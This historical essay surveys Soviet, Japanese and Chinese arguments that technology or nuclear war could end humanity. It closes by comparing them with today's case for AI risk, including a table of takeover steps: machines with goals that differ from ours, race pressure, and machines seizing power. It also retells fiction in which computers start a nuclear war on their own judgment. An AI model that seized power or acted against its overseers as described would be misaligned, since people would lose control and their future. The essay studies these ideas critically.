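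According to Vladimir Lipunov's *Fermi's Paradox* (1998), he changed his mind again in his last paper, from 1985. He gave up the idea that humanity is unique and proposed that intelligence may arise often but is a dead end, and that the civilisations it produces soon destroy themselves.

Shklovsky reasoned from the growth of energy use. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. At 3% growth a year, people would use the Sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years, and at 1% in about three thousand. Both periods are very short compared with the galaxy's age of ten billion years or more. If even a few older civilisations had kept growing, astronomers ought to see enormous engineering works, which Shklovsky called space miracles, but they see none. He inferred that civilisations stop growing early, either because they lose interest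 in technology or because they perish. He saw no sign of a limit to technical development, so he chose the second explanation.

He supported this with biology. About a billion species have lived on Earth and perhaps two million remain, and he thought intelligence might be an overgrown organ, like the huge bodies of the dinosaurs. The comparison is weak, because dinosaurs flourished for more than 150 million years until an asteroid struck. Most species do die out, but that doesn't show whether intelligence causes extinction.

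Silence fits several explanations equally well. The sky would be silent if civilisations almost never began, and also if they began often but died young, so someone who thought these equally likely before hearing nothing should still think so afterwards. Our own existence tells us almost nothing about how often intelligence arises, because every observer lives on a planet where it did. The physicist Brandon Carter took this further in 1983, in an argument for our uniqueness that *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* calls independent and powerful. Intelligence took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear on Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the rare planets with observers would be those where it appeared just in time, as it did on ours. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) is certain that the right explanation of the silence will reveal something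 about humanity's future. If Carter is right, the news is good, because the difficult part was the appearance of intelligence, which has already happened here.

Shklovsky's explanation also allows almost no exceptions. If a million civilisations had arisen and 99.9% had destroyed themselves, a thousand would remain, and just one that spread would break the silence. Whatever destroyed them would have to work on every kind of creature under every kind of government. Nuclear war is a poor candidate because it requires rival powers and a run of bad decisions.

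A single signal from a civilisation a million years old would refute the strict version of the hypothesis. Microbes on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth would support the hypothesis, because they would make the rival theory that life rarely begins less likely. Neither has been found so far, and the lack of signals alone gives no reason to expect humanity to die out early.

### Restraint that must keep up with power

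Nazaretyan (1948–2019), a Moscow psychologist, thought that Earth's own history holds evidence on the question. From the early 1990s he argued that the more powerful a society's technology is, the better its means of restraining people must be if it is to survive. He wrote this as

S = f(R) / g(T),

where S is a society's stability against dangers it creates itself, R is the quality of its restraints (laws, morals and customs), T is the power of its technology, and f and g grow with R and T. If T jumps while R stays the same, S falls. Better technology also protects a society against droughts and enemies, so giving it up is no solution.

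His most vivid example was a report about a hill tribe in Indochina that obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. The hunters wiped out their game and then shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. For larger societies he used what he called the bloodshed ratio, the number of people killed in a given period divided by the population. He believed this ratio had fallen over thousands of years even though weapons had become far deadlier, and he took the decline as a sign that restraint had grown.

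There are too few prehistoric skeletons to tell us much about the early part of that trend. The recent part has a deeper flaw, because nobody could have calculated the ratio after a war that killed everyone. Imagine a hundred planets like ours in 1950, each with an even chance of such a war by 2000, decided by luck alone. Scholars on about fifty of them would be alive to look back, and they could all report that killing had declined. This would look like evidence of growing wisdom, even though wisdom had played no part. The records of smaller societies are more useful, because when one of them destroys itself, its neighbours are still there to describe it.

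One such record comes from New Zealand. Māori tribes acquired muskets in the early nineteenth century, and those who got them first slaughtered those who had none. The wars killed perhaps 20,000 out of 100,000 people before they died down in the 1830s. This looks like a sudden rise in T, with R lagging. But Māori society survived, and one reason the fighting stopped was that by then every tribe had muskets and attacking had become dangerous. If Nazaretyan counts mutual fear as restraint, then restraint means whatever keeps a society alive, and his hypothesis is true by definition. If he does not, the Māori are at least a partial counterexample.

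He could make it testable by measuring restraint before the outcome is known and stating how long it may lag behind power. He gave no units for R and no time limit, so a defender can always attribute a society's survival to unnoticed restraint and its ruin to restraint that came too late. Applying the rule to the whole world raises another problem. When many tribes acquire rifles, some destroy themselves and the more restrained ones remain, so average restraint rises. But there is only one humanity, so after a global nuclear war there would be no other, more restrained one to take over.

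## What did Japanese thinkers argue after Hiroshima?

The hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 led Kurchatov and his colleagues to draft an article that nobody printed. It also changed the mind of the physicist Yukawa Hideki, and by the end of March a national newspaper had published his own article on its front page. Yukawa feared that atomic weapons would destroy humankind, and two popular storytellers, Komatsu Sakyō and Tezuka Osamu, imagined how machines might do so. The philosopher Nishitani Keiji feared spiritual ruin, in which people live on as parts of a mechanical world. His older colleague Tanabe Hajime feared mass death, but also thought that people had forgotten how to face death. Umesao Tadao, an ethnologist, planned a book on the future of humankind but left only an outline.

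### Yukawa's nine days

Yukawa won Japan's first Nobel Prize in 1949 for predicting the particle that holds atomic nuclei together. During the war he had taken a small and apparently reluctant part in the navy's atomic bomb research. In autumn 1945 he wrote that people ought to control machines but might be overwhelmed by them instead. After that he mostly kept out of public argument, and he later said that in five years in America he had never discussed the uses of atomic energy with anyone.

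On 21 March 1954, five days after a newspaper broke the story of the poisoned fishing crew, Hideki Yukawa arrived in Kochi, a fishing region, to see a primary school unveil a bust of him. Reporters at the station asked him about the crew, and he replied that the matter was outside his research. The next evening he told about two thousand people that he was a selfish man and would leave atomic energy to others. On 30 March the *Mainichi* newspaper printed his essay, which described atomic power as a turning point for humankind.

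Ohkubo (2025), in *Professor Hideki Yukawa's Anguish and a Lifelong Decision During a Three-Day Visit*, follows Yukawa almost hour by hour and dates the change to the night of 22 March, when he went drinking with old schoolfriends. Ohkubo credits the friends, Yukawa's wife, Yukawa's own character and the bold spirit of the province, which is also Ohkubo's own. No record of the party survives, so Ohkubo reconstructs it from parties he has attended himself. A simpler reason to doubt his account is that Yukawa had already said in the lecture, before the party, that atomic energy was leading humankind towards ruin and that only worldwide cooperation could avert the danger. Yukawa probably changed his mind that week about whose job it was to give this warning.

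In the lecture and the essay, Yukawa argued that people cannot reverse scientific knowledge or agree to forget it. Even if the civilised countries lay in ruins, he said, somebody elsewhere would begin studying nature again. One country could not escape the danger by holding back, he argued, because others would do the research. He compared atomic power to a wild beast that even its keeper can no longer fully control. Its effects also cross borders, so the fates of all peoples are tied together. He concluded that protecting humankind from atomic power must rank above every other aim.

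In the lecture he had used the spread of knowledge to excuse physicists who carry on regardless, but in the full argument he treats it as a reason for countries to act together, since none can remove the danger alone.

Comparing the bomb to a beast is partly right, because the test surprised its own designers and nobody could bring the fallout back. But unlike a beast, a bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, and the comparison leaves out the people who gave the order.

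Ranking survival first also leaves open how to secure it. Yukawa promoted a world federation for the rest of his life. That follows fairly naturally if the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is permanent and rivals cannot trust one another. But a federation able to stop any country from ever building a bomb would need enormous powers of inspection and force, which again raises Jaspers's fear of a world dictatorship. Governments have also made some progress without a federation. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined.

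Yukawa's plainest warning about extinction was the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which he signed in July 1955. He was the only one of its eleven signatories from outside Europe and North America. In another essay from 1954, he warned that applied science can have large unintended effects and may lead to heaven or hell. *Hideki Yukawa's Words about Nuclear Power Development -2-* (2011), a blog post from three months after the Fukushima reactor accident, credits him with predicting such disasters. That is generous, because the essay does not mention reactors and its warning is about applied science in general.

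### Tanabe and the age of death

Tanabe (1885–1962) published "Memento Mori" in 1958, the year Anders visited Hiroshima. The Nanzan Institute for Religion and Culture's *Philosophers Database Tanabe Hajime* lists a 1959 English translation of the essay. Tanabe and Nishitani belonged to the Kyoto School, whose philosophers combined Buddhist and European ideas. Both had studied with Heidegger, as had Anders and Jonas.

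Tanabe's title, "Memento Mori", is Latin for "remember that you must die", and he connected it with a psalm that asks God to teach us to number our days. In the atomic age, he thought, nobody could count on tomorrow, so this was literally an age of death. He argued that modern people treat life as the highest good and science as the way to get more of it, and therefore avoid thinking about death. But the science they pursued for the sake of life has given them weapons that threaten everyone's life. Tanabe concluded that a philosophy built on life alone had refuted itself, and that people had to start again from death.

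The period he described as an age of death was also the healthiest Japan had known. Life expectancy for Japanese women rose from about 54 years in 1947 to about 70 in 1960. Both descriptions can be true, because science had made it rarer to die young and had also made it possible for everyone to die at once. But they show that only part of science had turned against life. That is not enough to refute a philosophy that values life, because someone who wants people to live can consistently welcome penicillin and oppose the bomb.

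Tanabe explained his alternative with a Zen story. At a funeral, a pupil knocks on the coffin and asks whether the person inside is alive or dead. His teacher refuses to say. Only after the teacher dies does the pupil see that the refusal was a kindness, because he had to find the answer for himself, and he feels the teacher still at work in him. Tanabe, whose wife had died in 1951, believed that love joins the dead and the living in an "existential communion that transcends life and death", in the words of a passage translated in *Together with the Dead*. His model was the bodhisattva, who in Buddhism postpones final release to help others. He thought "absolute nothingness" makes this communion possible. He identified this nothingness with love, rather than a void, and believed that through it a person gives up the self and receives life back from others.

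This communion needs somebody who is still alive. If a war killed everyone, the dead would have nobody left to act through, and humanity would suffer the "double death" that Horstmann later recommended. Tanabe's idea therefore implies that the living owe it to the dead to keep humanity going, a reason Jonas did not use. A reader who does not believe in resurrection can accept a modest version, because much of what the dead worked for depends on later people to carry it on. The idea has a practical weakness, since someone who has made peace with death may also find it easier to accept a war.

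### How Nishitani's masters become servants

Nishitani (1900–1990) published *Religion and Nothingness* in Japanese in 1961. In its third essay, which Yamamoto Seisaku translated separately as *Nihilism and Sunyata*, he calls the relation to science one of the most fundamental problems facing all religions. His argument about machines has five steps.

1. Everything obeys the laws of nature, but in different ways. When a man throws a piece of bread and a dog jumps for it, the bread merely falls. The dog makes use of the laws by instinct, and the man can learn what they are and use them on purpose.
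2. People gain freedom from these laws by obeying them. An engineer who wants to fly has to follow the laws of lift and weight exactly.
3. Machines take this furthest. In lines that *Crypto-Nihilism* quotes, Nishitani wrote that the laws "find their purest expression in machines", purer than in anything nature produces. Yet machines also give people their greatest freedom from those laws.
4. To benefit from machines, people have to become regular and calculable themselves. Work and then the rest of life grow mechanical, and the controllers end up controlled.
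5. Science also describes a world that is indifferent to human purposes, so it cannot tell people what to do with their freedom. They fall back on whatever they happen to want. Nishitani called this a life of "raw and impetuous desire", in a passage that *Emptiness as a Self-Emptying United with Being* reproduces.

Nishitani thought that nihility, the sense that nothing gives life a point, lay beneath all this. *Toward a Dialectics of Emptiness* explains that he connected it with the death of God in Europe and with Descartes, who left the thinking self alone in a world of dead matter. Busy people may not notice nihility, and he thought this made it worse.

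Nishitani's argument is weakest where it moves from people using machines to machines ruling them. A sailor trims the sails to suit the wind, but nobody would say that the wind governs the ship. A factory worker who has to keep pace with a conveyor belt is obeying the manager who set its speed, and the laws of motion would allow a slower belt. Nishitani confuses working conditions, which people can change, with laws of nature. Adding that people depend on their machines would fix the argument, as it fixes Berdyaev's.

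His account of desire does not have this problem. A person who treats every wish as a command is easy to steer, and anyone who can predict those wishes can steer that person without giving an order.

Nishitani's remedy was *śūnyatā*, Sanskrit for emptiness. In Mahayana Buddhism, this means that nothing exists by itself, the human self included, because everything depends on other things. He distinguished it sharply from nihility, which negates the world, whereas emptiness lets each thing be what it is. In his view, a person who truly saw this would stop treating the self as an owner and the world as its material, and could use machines without craving what they supply. He may be right, but the remedy changes only one person at a time, so a factory owner who attained it would still have competitors who had not.

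Nishitani wrote that in the mechanical world the human way of being "is edged out of the picture or even obliterated", a line quoted in *Nature Denaturalized and Humans Dehumanized*. This can sound like a prediction of extinction, but the same sentence says that we continue to live in this world. He did discuss a physical end in an essay on science and Zen, using the story of a monk who asks whether anything will survive the fire that destroys the universe. The master answers that nothing will. Nishitani read this as a call to let go of the self rather than to prevent the destruction.

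### Umesao's outline

Umesao (1920–2010), who trained as an ecologist, became the first director of Japan's National Museum of Ethnology. In *"Umesao Tadao chosakushū" zen 22-kan kaidai*, a guide to Umesao's collected works, Nakamaki (2013) thinks he was probably the first to use the term "global age", about two decades before talk of globalisation became common. Around 1970 Umesao planned *The Future of Humankind* as part of a publisher's history of the world, but he was busy with the Osaka world's fair and then with founding the museum, and he never wrote it.

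In the outline's last headings, Umesao set reason against wisdom and promised a light beyond the darkness. In a lecture from the same period, he called science humanity's *gō*, the Japanese word for karma, the past deeds that bind a person to their consequences. In everyday speech, the word also means an urge that people cannot shake off. He thought people would go on investigating the world even if it harmed them, much as Yukawa had told his audience in Kochi. That may be why he looked beyond reason for a way out, since he saw reasoning as part of the urge.

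Headings don't include the reasoning behind them, so we can't tell whether the darkness meant extinction or what wisdom was supposed to do. The claim about science is easier to judge. When biologists suspended their gene-splicing experiments in 1974, they showed that researchers can at least delay acting on the urge.

### Komatsu's empty countries

Umesao helped to launch futures studies in Japan in 1968, with colleagues including the novelist Komatsu (1931–2011). In Komatsu's *Fukkatsu no hi* (1964), translated as *Virus: The Day of Resurrection*, an engineered virus kills nearly everyone except the people at research stations in Antarctica. One survivor works out that an earthquake in the empty United States "may lead to nuclear Armageddon", according to Blackwell's synopsis.

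The danger comes from an automatic system that an American general switched on before he died. It will mistake the earthquake for an attack and launch missiles at the Soviet Union, where a similar system will reply. Two volunteers travel to Washington to turn it off and arrive too late. The two countries destroy each other's cities after everyone in them is dead. (Radiation from the bombs then makes the virus harmless, so the survivors can go home.)

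Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, finds that most nuclear wars in fiction begin by accident or without any stated cause. Komatsu gives his accidental war a definite cause. The virus leaves nobody on hand to turn off the launch system, but the war also requires a detector that can mistake a natural event for an attack and a launch system that does not wait for a person.

False signals have occurred. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight on clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If a serious false alarm occurred once every ten years and officers wrongly believed one in a hundred, an accidental war would occur about once every thousand years. Without the officers, it would occur about once every ten years.

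Governments have a reason to take that risk, because an enemy who could kill the leaders before they gave an order might be tempted to strike first. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that could pass on the order to launch after its leaders were dead. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to agree, so Komatsu was right that governments would be tempted to automate retaliation, but the Soviet Union did not go as far as he imagined.

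Komatsu was more hopeful in conversation. He told the Dutch journalist Oltmans (1975), in *Asu no chikyû sedai no tameni*, that the hydrogen bomb had pushed America and the Soviet Union into finding a way to live with each other, and that people never look for coexistence unless weapons this inhuman threaten them. This is consistent with the novel because, in his view, fear makes people careful, and a machine that launches missiles by itself has no fear to restrain it.

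### Tezuka's two certain computers

Tezuka (1928–1989), the most famous Japanese comic artist, serialised the Future volume of *Phoenix* from December 1967 to September 1968. According to the official synopsis, it takes place in the year 3404, when the Earth is dying and people live deep underground in five great cities, each governed by a computer. A young officer called Masato runs away with Tamami, an alien in human form whom the authorities want dead. The computers of two cities quarrel over him, and because each has calculated that it is right, they go to war. Nuclear explosions destroy all five cities, including the three that were not involved.

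This can happen without either computer malfunctioning, because they serve different cities and can correctly calculate different answers. A computer that protects its city could still choose a war that destroys it if it is overconfident that the other will back down. Suppose a computer gains 1 point if only the other gives way, loses 1 if it alone gives way, loses 100 if neither does, and gains or loses nothing if both do. Standing firm is then the better choice for a computer that puts the chance of the other giving way above 99%. If both computers do, both stand firm and both cities are destroyed. Human governments can be overconfident too, but here the citizens have stopped judging for themselves, so nobody is in a position to propose a compromise.

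Humanity dies out completely in Tezuka's story, but not permanently. The phoenix makes Masato immortal, and he waits for billions of years while life evolves again. Intelligent slugs appear, build a civilisation and wipe themselves out in a war. Human beings eventually return, and the phoenix hopes that this time they will learn to use life properly. Huzar believed in a similar cycle, and Shklovsky suspected that intelligence generally destroys itself. The story is not evidence for either view, because Tezuka invented both wars and their outcomes.

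## Did Chinese thinkers argue that technology could end humanity?

China's best-known thinkers rarely argued explicitly that technology could end humanity. Zhang Taiyan hoped for the end of humankind and Jin Yuelin expected it, but neither thought that machines or weapons would cause it. The best-documented Chinese position on the subject is the government's insistence that no war could wipe out humanity, which it maintained while Komatsu and Tezuka were imagining a world emptied by nuclear war.

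### Evil progresses too

Zhang (1869–1936) was a classical scholar who spent three years in a Shanghai prison for insulting the emperor and calling for revolution. According to a University of Tokyo lecture by Lin Shaoyang, he was released in June 1906 and went straight to Tokyo, where revolutionaries were plotting against the Qing dynasty. Educated Chinese had learned about evolution mainly from Yan Fu's loose translation of a book by Thomas Huxley. The historian Wang Fan-sen writes that they equated evolution with progress and came to see every kind of change as improvement.

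Zhang replied in 1906 that good and evil both progress, and so do pleasure and pain. He wrote that tigers eat people but do not slaughter other tigers. Early humans fought over caves and pasture with their hands and clods of earth. Then they formed states and fought with spears and later firearms, until a single war could kill a million people.

Zhang went on to say that if the whole world united and disarmed, people would attack one another by cunning and do even more harm than before. He saw weapons as a symptom of growing intelligence. He also named no point at which evil would overwhelm everything, because he thought good was growing too. In *Two Faces of Evolution*, Gao (2018) reads the argument as a Buddhist and Daoist attack on the idea that history moves in one direction.

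A year later, in "On the Five Negations", Zhang described abolishing government, settlements, humankind, all living things and finally the world. People would see through the illusion of the self and stop having children. He included all living things because he reasoned that any surviving creature might evolve into people again, who would set up states again. Zhang saw human extinction as a release that people would reach through insight, and technology played no part in it.

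### Science on trial

In his 1920 report on Europe, Liang Qichao compared science to a great shadow that Europeans had chased like lost travellers in a desert, hoping it would guide them, only to see it vanish. He reasoned that Europeans had come to think that laws as strict as those of physics govern the mind. If that is true, nobody chooses freely and nobody is to blame for anything, so life becomes a scramble for bread. He called the First World War the penalty for living by this belief.

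Liang therefore blamed a philosophy more than poison gas or artillery. He added a note asking readers not to misunderstand him, saying that science was not all-powerful but that he did not accept it was bankrupt. He expected civilisation to continue and China to help repair Europe's.

Three years later the philosopher Zhang Junmai told students in Beijing that science, however far it developed, could never settle how a person should live, because the answer depends on intuition and free will. The geologist Ding Wenjiang replied that a metaphysical ghost had possessed Zhang, and dozens of writers joined the debate. Ding blamed the war on politicians and educators, most of whom, he said, were still unscientific. This understates the chemists' responsibility, since the politicians could not have made poison gas without them.

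Hu Shi, a philosopher on Ding's side, came closer to the question of human survival in his preface to the collected essays. He wrote that the individual, the "small self", dies but humanity, the "great self", does not, and that living for humanity is the highest religion. He presented this as a lesson of biology and sociology, but the evidence from biology supports nearly the opposite view, because most species that ever lived have died out. Human extinction would also end the only kind of immortality Hu offered.

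Jin (1895–1984), China's leading logician, did not share that confidence. In *Lun Dao* ("On the Way", 1940) he wrote that he was pessimistic about humankind and that evolution would probably eliminate it. He blamed human nature. He thought people were too impure a mixture, and that those who came nearest to the ideal tended to be lonely and of no use to society. Like von Wright fifty years later, he regarded extinction with some calm, and he did not describe a process that would cause it.

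### Mao counts the survivors

In January 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan, the Chinese leadership decided to build an atomic bomb. Two weeks later, Mao Zedong told Finland's first ambassador to China that the Americans could not annihilate 600 million people with their "small stack of atom bombs" (Mao 1955, *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb*). Even if the bombs blew up the Earth, he added, it would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system.

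The first claim was reasonable at the time, because the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and more than eight in ten Chinese people lived in the countryside. The second claim has the same flaw as von Wright's view from the cosmos, because a communist victory would not matter on that scale either.

Mao also told the ambassador that the First World War had brought down the tsar and the Second had brought communists to power in China and eastern Europe, so a third would finish off the ruling classes of America and Britain. Two wars are weak evidence of a trend, and both left the winners with farms and cities from which they could rebuild.

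In November 1957, Mao told delegates from more than sixty communist parties in Moscow how many people he thought a nuclear war might kill. In a translation from the Soviet archives, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957), he guessed that a third of the world's 2.7 billion people might die, but thought even that was too low and that the toll might be half or more. He had argued about this with the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru, who was more pessimistic. Mao told Nehru that the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

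The estimated death toll had some basis. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans, later recalled that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their own attack to kill about 600 million people, excluding deaths from fire and Soviet retaliation. The recovery is also arithmetically possible. Doubling from 1,350 million takes growth of 1.4% a year over fifty years, or 0.7% a year over a hundred, and the world's population was growing faster than that in the late 1950s.

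But the population was growing with the help of harvests, hospitals and vaccines, and Mao did not explain how the survivors of a nuclear war would have these. No one in 1957 knew about nuclear winter. Mao also gave no reason why a war that killed half of humanity would remove every capitalist government and leave the communist ones in place.

In the same Moscow speech, Mao said that the socialist countries should use every means to obtain fifteen years of peace, and he presented the death of half of humanity as a worst case that the other side might impose. UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) repeats a cruder remark that he reportedly made to a Yugoslav visitor in 1957, that China could lose 300 million people and still have many left. The remark is second-hand, and Yugoslavia and China soon became bitter enemies, so it may be unreliable, but it applies the reasoning of the Moscow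 speech to China alone.

It is hard to know how much of this Mao believed. A country without the bomb has good reason to appear unimpressed by it. In April 1956, he told his Politburo that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want others to bully it (Mao, *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting*, 1956), which suggests he did not think the weapon harmless. When China tested one in October 1964, its government announced in *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) that it was acting "under compulsion", and it still called the bomb a paper tiger. Bravado explains what Mao said to a foreign ambassador better than what he said to allies in a closed hall, though he may also have wanted to strengthen his allies' resolve.

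### The quarrel over the ruins

The party journal *Red Flag* turned Mao's view into doctrine in April 1960 with an article called "Long Live Leninism!", reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Sino-Soviet Split Document Archive*. "Long Live Leninism!" argued that the masses, not technique, decide the fate of mankind. As evidence, it cited the 1930s, when some Chinese had wrongly thought that Japan's better weapons made defeat certain, and the Korean War, in which Chinese troops had held off a far better-equipped American army. If the imperialists started a nuclear war, it concluded, the result would be their own speedy destruction and "certainly not the so-called annihilation of mankind". The victors would quickly build a civilisation thousands of times higher than capitalism on the debris.

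This view is the reverse of Ellul's, since it gives technology almost no power over history. The examples show that a poorly armed side can win a war, but not that it can survive a war fought with hydrogen bombs, because courage does not protect against fallout.

The Soviet party replied in an open letter of July 1963, also in the Marxists Internet Archive. It pointed out that the bomb would kill people of every class, including millions of workers for every monopolist. It asked whether the Chinese had consulted the workers of the capitalist countries about dying for the revolution, and who would build the beautiful future if exploiters and exploited lay under the same ruins.

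Beijing protested that it had never proposed to start a war. The Press's *Chou Says Most Want Revolution* (1963) carried a Chinese reply asking where and when anyone had advocated launching a war to build a civilisation on corpses. The Chinese were right about the wording, because the war in the *Red Flag* passage begins with an imperialist attack. But a government that expects a splendid world after a nuclear war has less reason to avoid steps that might lead to one.

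The two governments disagreed about what Mao had said. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) accused the Chinese of publishing a softened text, in which Mao said China would clench its teeth and postpone construction if war came. In the Soviet record, Mao proposed to stop construction, have a trial of strength and build again afterwards. The archive translation agrees with the Soviet version, but it comes from the Russian record of the meeting, so it is weak evidence of what he said in Chinese. Mao did edit the Chinese text himself, according to the heading of *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957).

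The Chinese set out their reasons at length in the autumn of 1963. According to the Soviet reply, the Chinese statement of 1 September said that it was pessimistic and full of despair to believe everyone would perish, and that the real question was whether to resist American nuclear threats or surrender to them. A longer article of 19 November, which appears in Foreign Languages Press' *Documents of the CPC Great Debate Vol. II* (2022), makes three main points.

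The first argument is that the warning was old. The German socialist Karl Kautsky had written in 1932 that the next war would end civilisation, and civilisation survived that war. His mistake is a fair reason to distrust prophets, but we can infer very little from it about hydrogen bombs, which are thousands of times more powerful than the bombs he was writing about.

The article also argues that fear of extinction keeps the weak from fighting. Khrushchev had said that any small war might grow into a nuclear one and destroy "our Noah's Ark—the globe". If colonised peoples believed him, they could never take up arms, and whoever made nuclear threats would always win. Khrushchev had used much the same objection against Malenkov eight years earlier, and it is still the best argument on the Chinese side. But it is a reason not to say that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and has no bearing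 on whether one would.

Finally, the Chinese answered the charge of recklessness by accusing the Soviet leaders of it, since they had put missiles in Cuba and then had to take them out. The Chinese also wrote that revolutions need not lead to nuclear war, because nuclear weapons are useless in a civil war, where the two sides are mixed together. The Chinese party said that a socialist country must never use nuclear weapons first, and its government had called in July for their complete destruction, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The point about Cuba is strong, but the one about civil wars is weaker, since outside powers tend to join them, as both the Americans and the Chinese did in Korea.

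The Soviet reply of September 1963 predicts that some peoples might cease to exist and that the survivors would be set back by decades or perhaps centuries, but it does not assert that everyone would die. It says policy must not be made by asking whether half of mankind or all of it would perish. According to the reply, a Czechoslovak journalist told a senior Chinese official that his nation of 13 million might vanish completely, and the official answered that small countries would have to subordinate their interests to those of the whole camp. The story comes from a source hostile to China, but it shows that the half of humanity in Mao's estimate could include all of the Czechs.

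Beijing was probably right that some people would survive a nuclear war. It was also right that the difference between killing half of humanity and killing everyone matters, which Moscow refused to discuss. For anyone who cares about the human future, the survival of half is a reason to think extinction worse than a war that kills 1,350 million people. But it does not make such a war acceptable, and Mao's claim that it "would not be that bad" does not follow from his arithmetic.

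### After Mao

By the mid-1980s the party had relaxed its position. Deng Xiaoping told his generals in 1985 that a world war was avoidable for a long time, and he cut the army by a million men. The party evidently also allowed foreign warnings about civilisation to be printed, since Chinese readers could buy a translation of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that predicted a collapse of industry and population within a century if growth continued.

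Criticism of China itself was riskier. In 1983, during a campaign against "spiritual pollution", Wang Ruoshui lost his post as a deputy editor of the *People's Daily*. He had argued that even under socialism, people's own creations could come to rule over them. He meant mainly political power, but anyone making Ellul's argument about technology in China would have needed the same idea. The campaign also hit science fiction, and most of the magazines that printed it closed. Wang Lixiong's novel *Yellow Peril* came out in Canada in 1991 under a pen name, and the Chinese authorities banned it. In the novel, a Chinese civil war turns nuclear and the country's collapse drags down the rest of the world. In 1989 Liu Cixin, later famous for *The Three-Body Problem*, wrote a novel in which copied minds of the dead set up a republic inside the computer network. It reached readers only as a file on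 the internet.

Censorship partly explains the lack of such arguments in China. In the 1960s a Chinese author could hardly have published an argument that nuclear war would end humanity, when the party press was calling such talk intimidation. Readers could still come across the idea, because the *People's Daily* printed the Soviet open letter in full to refute it. Censorship also doesn't explain why Zhang, Liang and Jin didn't make the argument, since they wrote before the party took power and were worried about other things.

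Their silence about technology is some evidence that the argument was absent before 1949, but this evidence covers only a few famous men. China had hundreds of journals in the 1920s, and gas and bombers were in the news there as they were elsewhere. English-language histories of human extinction draw almost entirely on European and American authors, so they cannot show what those journals contained.

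Few such arguments are known from the last decades of the century, probably because too few people have looked for them. Around 2000 Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, began publishing on "ruin-causing knowledge", his term for knowledge that lets people do catastrophic harm. He argued that it grows along with useful knowledge, that nobody can unlearn it, and that the benefits of science do not cancel it out, because one disastrous use is enough. This extends Zhang's 1906 claim by adding that the process could end in catastrophe. Liu's argument appeared in an ordinary mainland journal on the philosophy of science, where anyone who reads Chinese could have found it.

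## Which of these arguments match today's case for AI risk, and which do not?

Čapek made the argument about competitive pressure, and Alfvén made most of the argument about gradual disempowerment. Lem came closest to describing misalignment. The philosophers' arguments match today's case less well than the storytellers' do, because most of the philosophers worried about technology as a whole and about people surviving it in a diminished form.

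Anyone who knows the modern argument can find parts of it in old books, so a resemblance proves little. Here, an older argument counts as a match only if the writer asserts the same premise and uses it to reach a similar conclusion.

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) mocked scholars who praise old authors for "anticipations" of later ones. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, who made some remarks in the 1320s about rulers carrying out the laws and the people making them. Modern scholars argued over whether he had discovered the separation of powers, the doctrine that liberty is safe only if different bodies do these two jobs. But Marsilius was following Aristotle and was not discussing liberty, and the doctrine grew out of a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody proposed until about two centuries after his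 death.

Skinner concluded that philosophy has no perennial problems, "only individual answers to individual questions". Taken literally, this would make it pointless to compare Čapek with anyone writing in 2026. Robert Lamb criticises Skinner's method in *Quentin Skinner’s Revised Historical Contextualism*. A weaker rule is enough for this comparison. Čapek cannot have meant to contribute to a debate about AI, but a reader can still check whether his novel contains the premise that states arm a dangerous ally because their neighbours do.

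Claims of influence need the same caution. In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Taylor and Dorin, who study the history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, describe today's debate as the continuation of a public conversation more than a hundred years old. People have discussed the subject for that long, but a resemblance between arguments doesn't show that later thinkers knew of the earlier ones.

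*Karel Capek's War with the Newts (1936) review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is a good example of what Skinner had in mind. The reviewer finds two modern ideas in the novel. One is orthogonality, the claim that high intelligence can go with any goal. The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different agents will seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal. But the newts' goals are not alien. They take the coast because they need it to live on, they hire lawyers, and they follow a former sergeant-major who resembles Hitler. Čapek also makes no general claim about what creatures with other goals would do. Neither idea passes the test, though race pressure, which also appears in the novel, does.

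### Who stated which step

For writers on nuclear weapons, the table counts the equivalent claim about the bomb.

| Step | Stated it | Came close | Denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build machines abler than themselves | Čapek, Lem, Alfvén | Anders, who thought people already felt inferior to machines | nobody directly |
| 2. Race pressure keeps the building going despite warnings | Čapek, Yukawa | Ellul, Sakharov | Grothendieck, in part |
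| 3. The machines' goals may not be ours, and we cannot reliably check | Lem, in separate works | Čapek, Dneprov | Jonas and Berdyaev, who thought machines have no goals of their own |
| 4. Machines take power, or people hand it over | Čapek (taking), Alfvén (handing over) | Berdyaev, Tezuka | Lem, on revolt |
| 5. Nobody can undo the loss | Alfvén on computers, Anders and Jonas on extinction | Ellul | Tezuka and Mao, who expected a recovery |
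| 6. Losing the human future is a very great loss | Jonas, Anders | Jaspers, Tanabe | Horstmann, Zhang Taiyan, von Wright |

Each of the six steps in today's case for AI risk appears in the work of at least one of these thinkers, but none of them covers all six. Čapek and Alfvén cover the most, with three each.

### Race pressure and the slow handover

In *War with the Newts*, a warning stops no one because countries fear their neighbours, just as AI developers in the modern argument keep going despite warnings because they fear losing the race.

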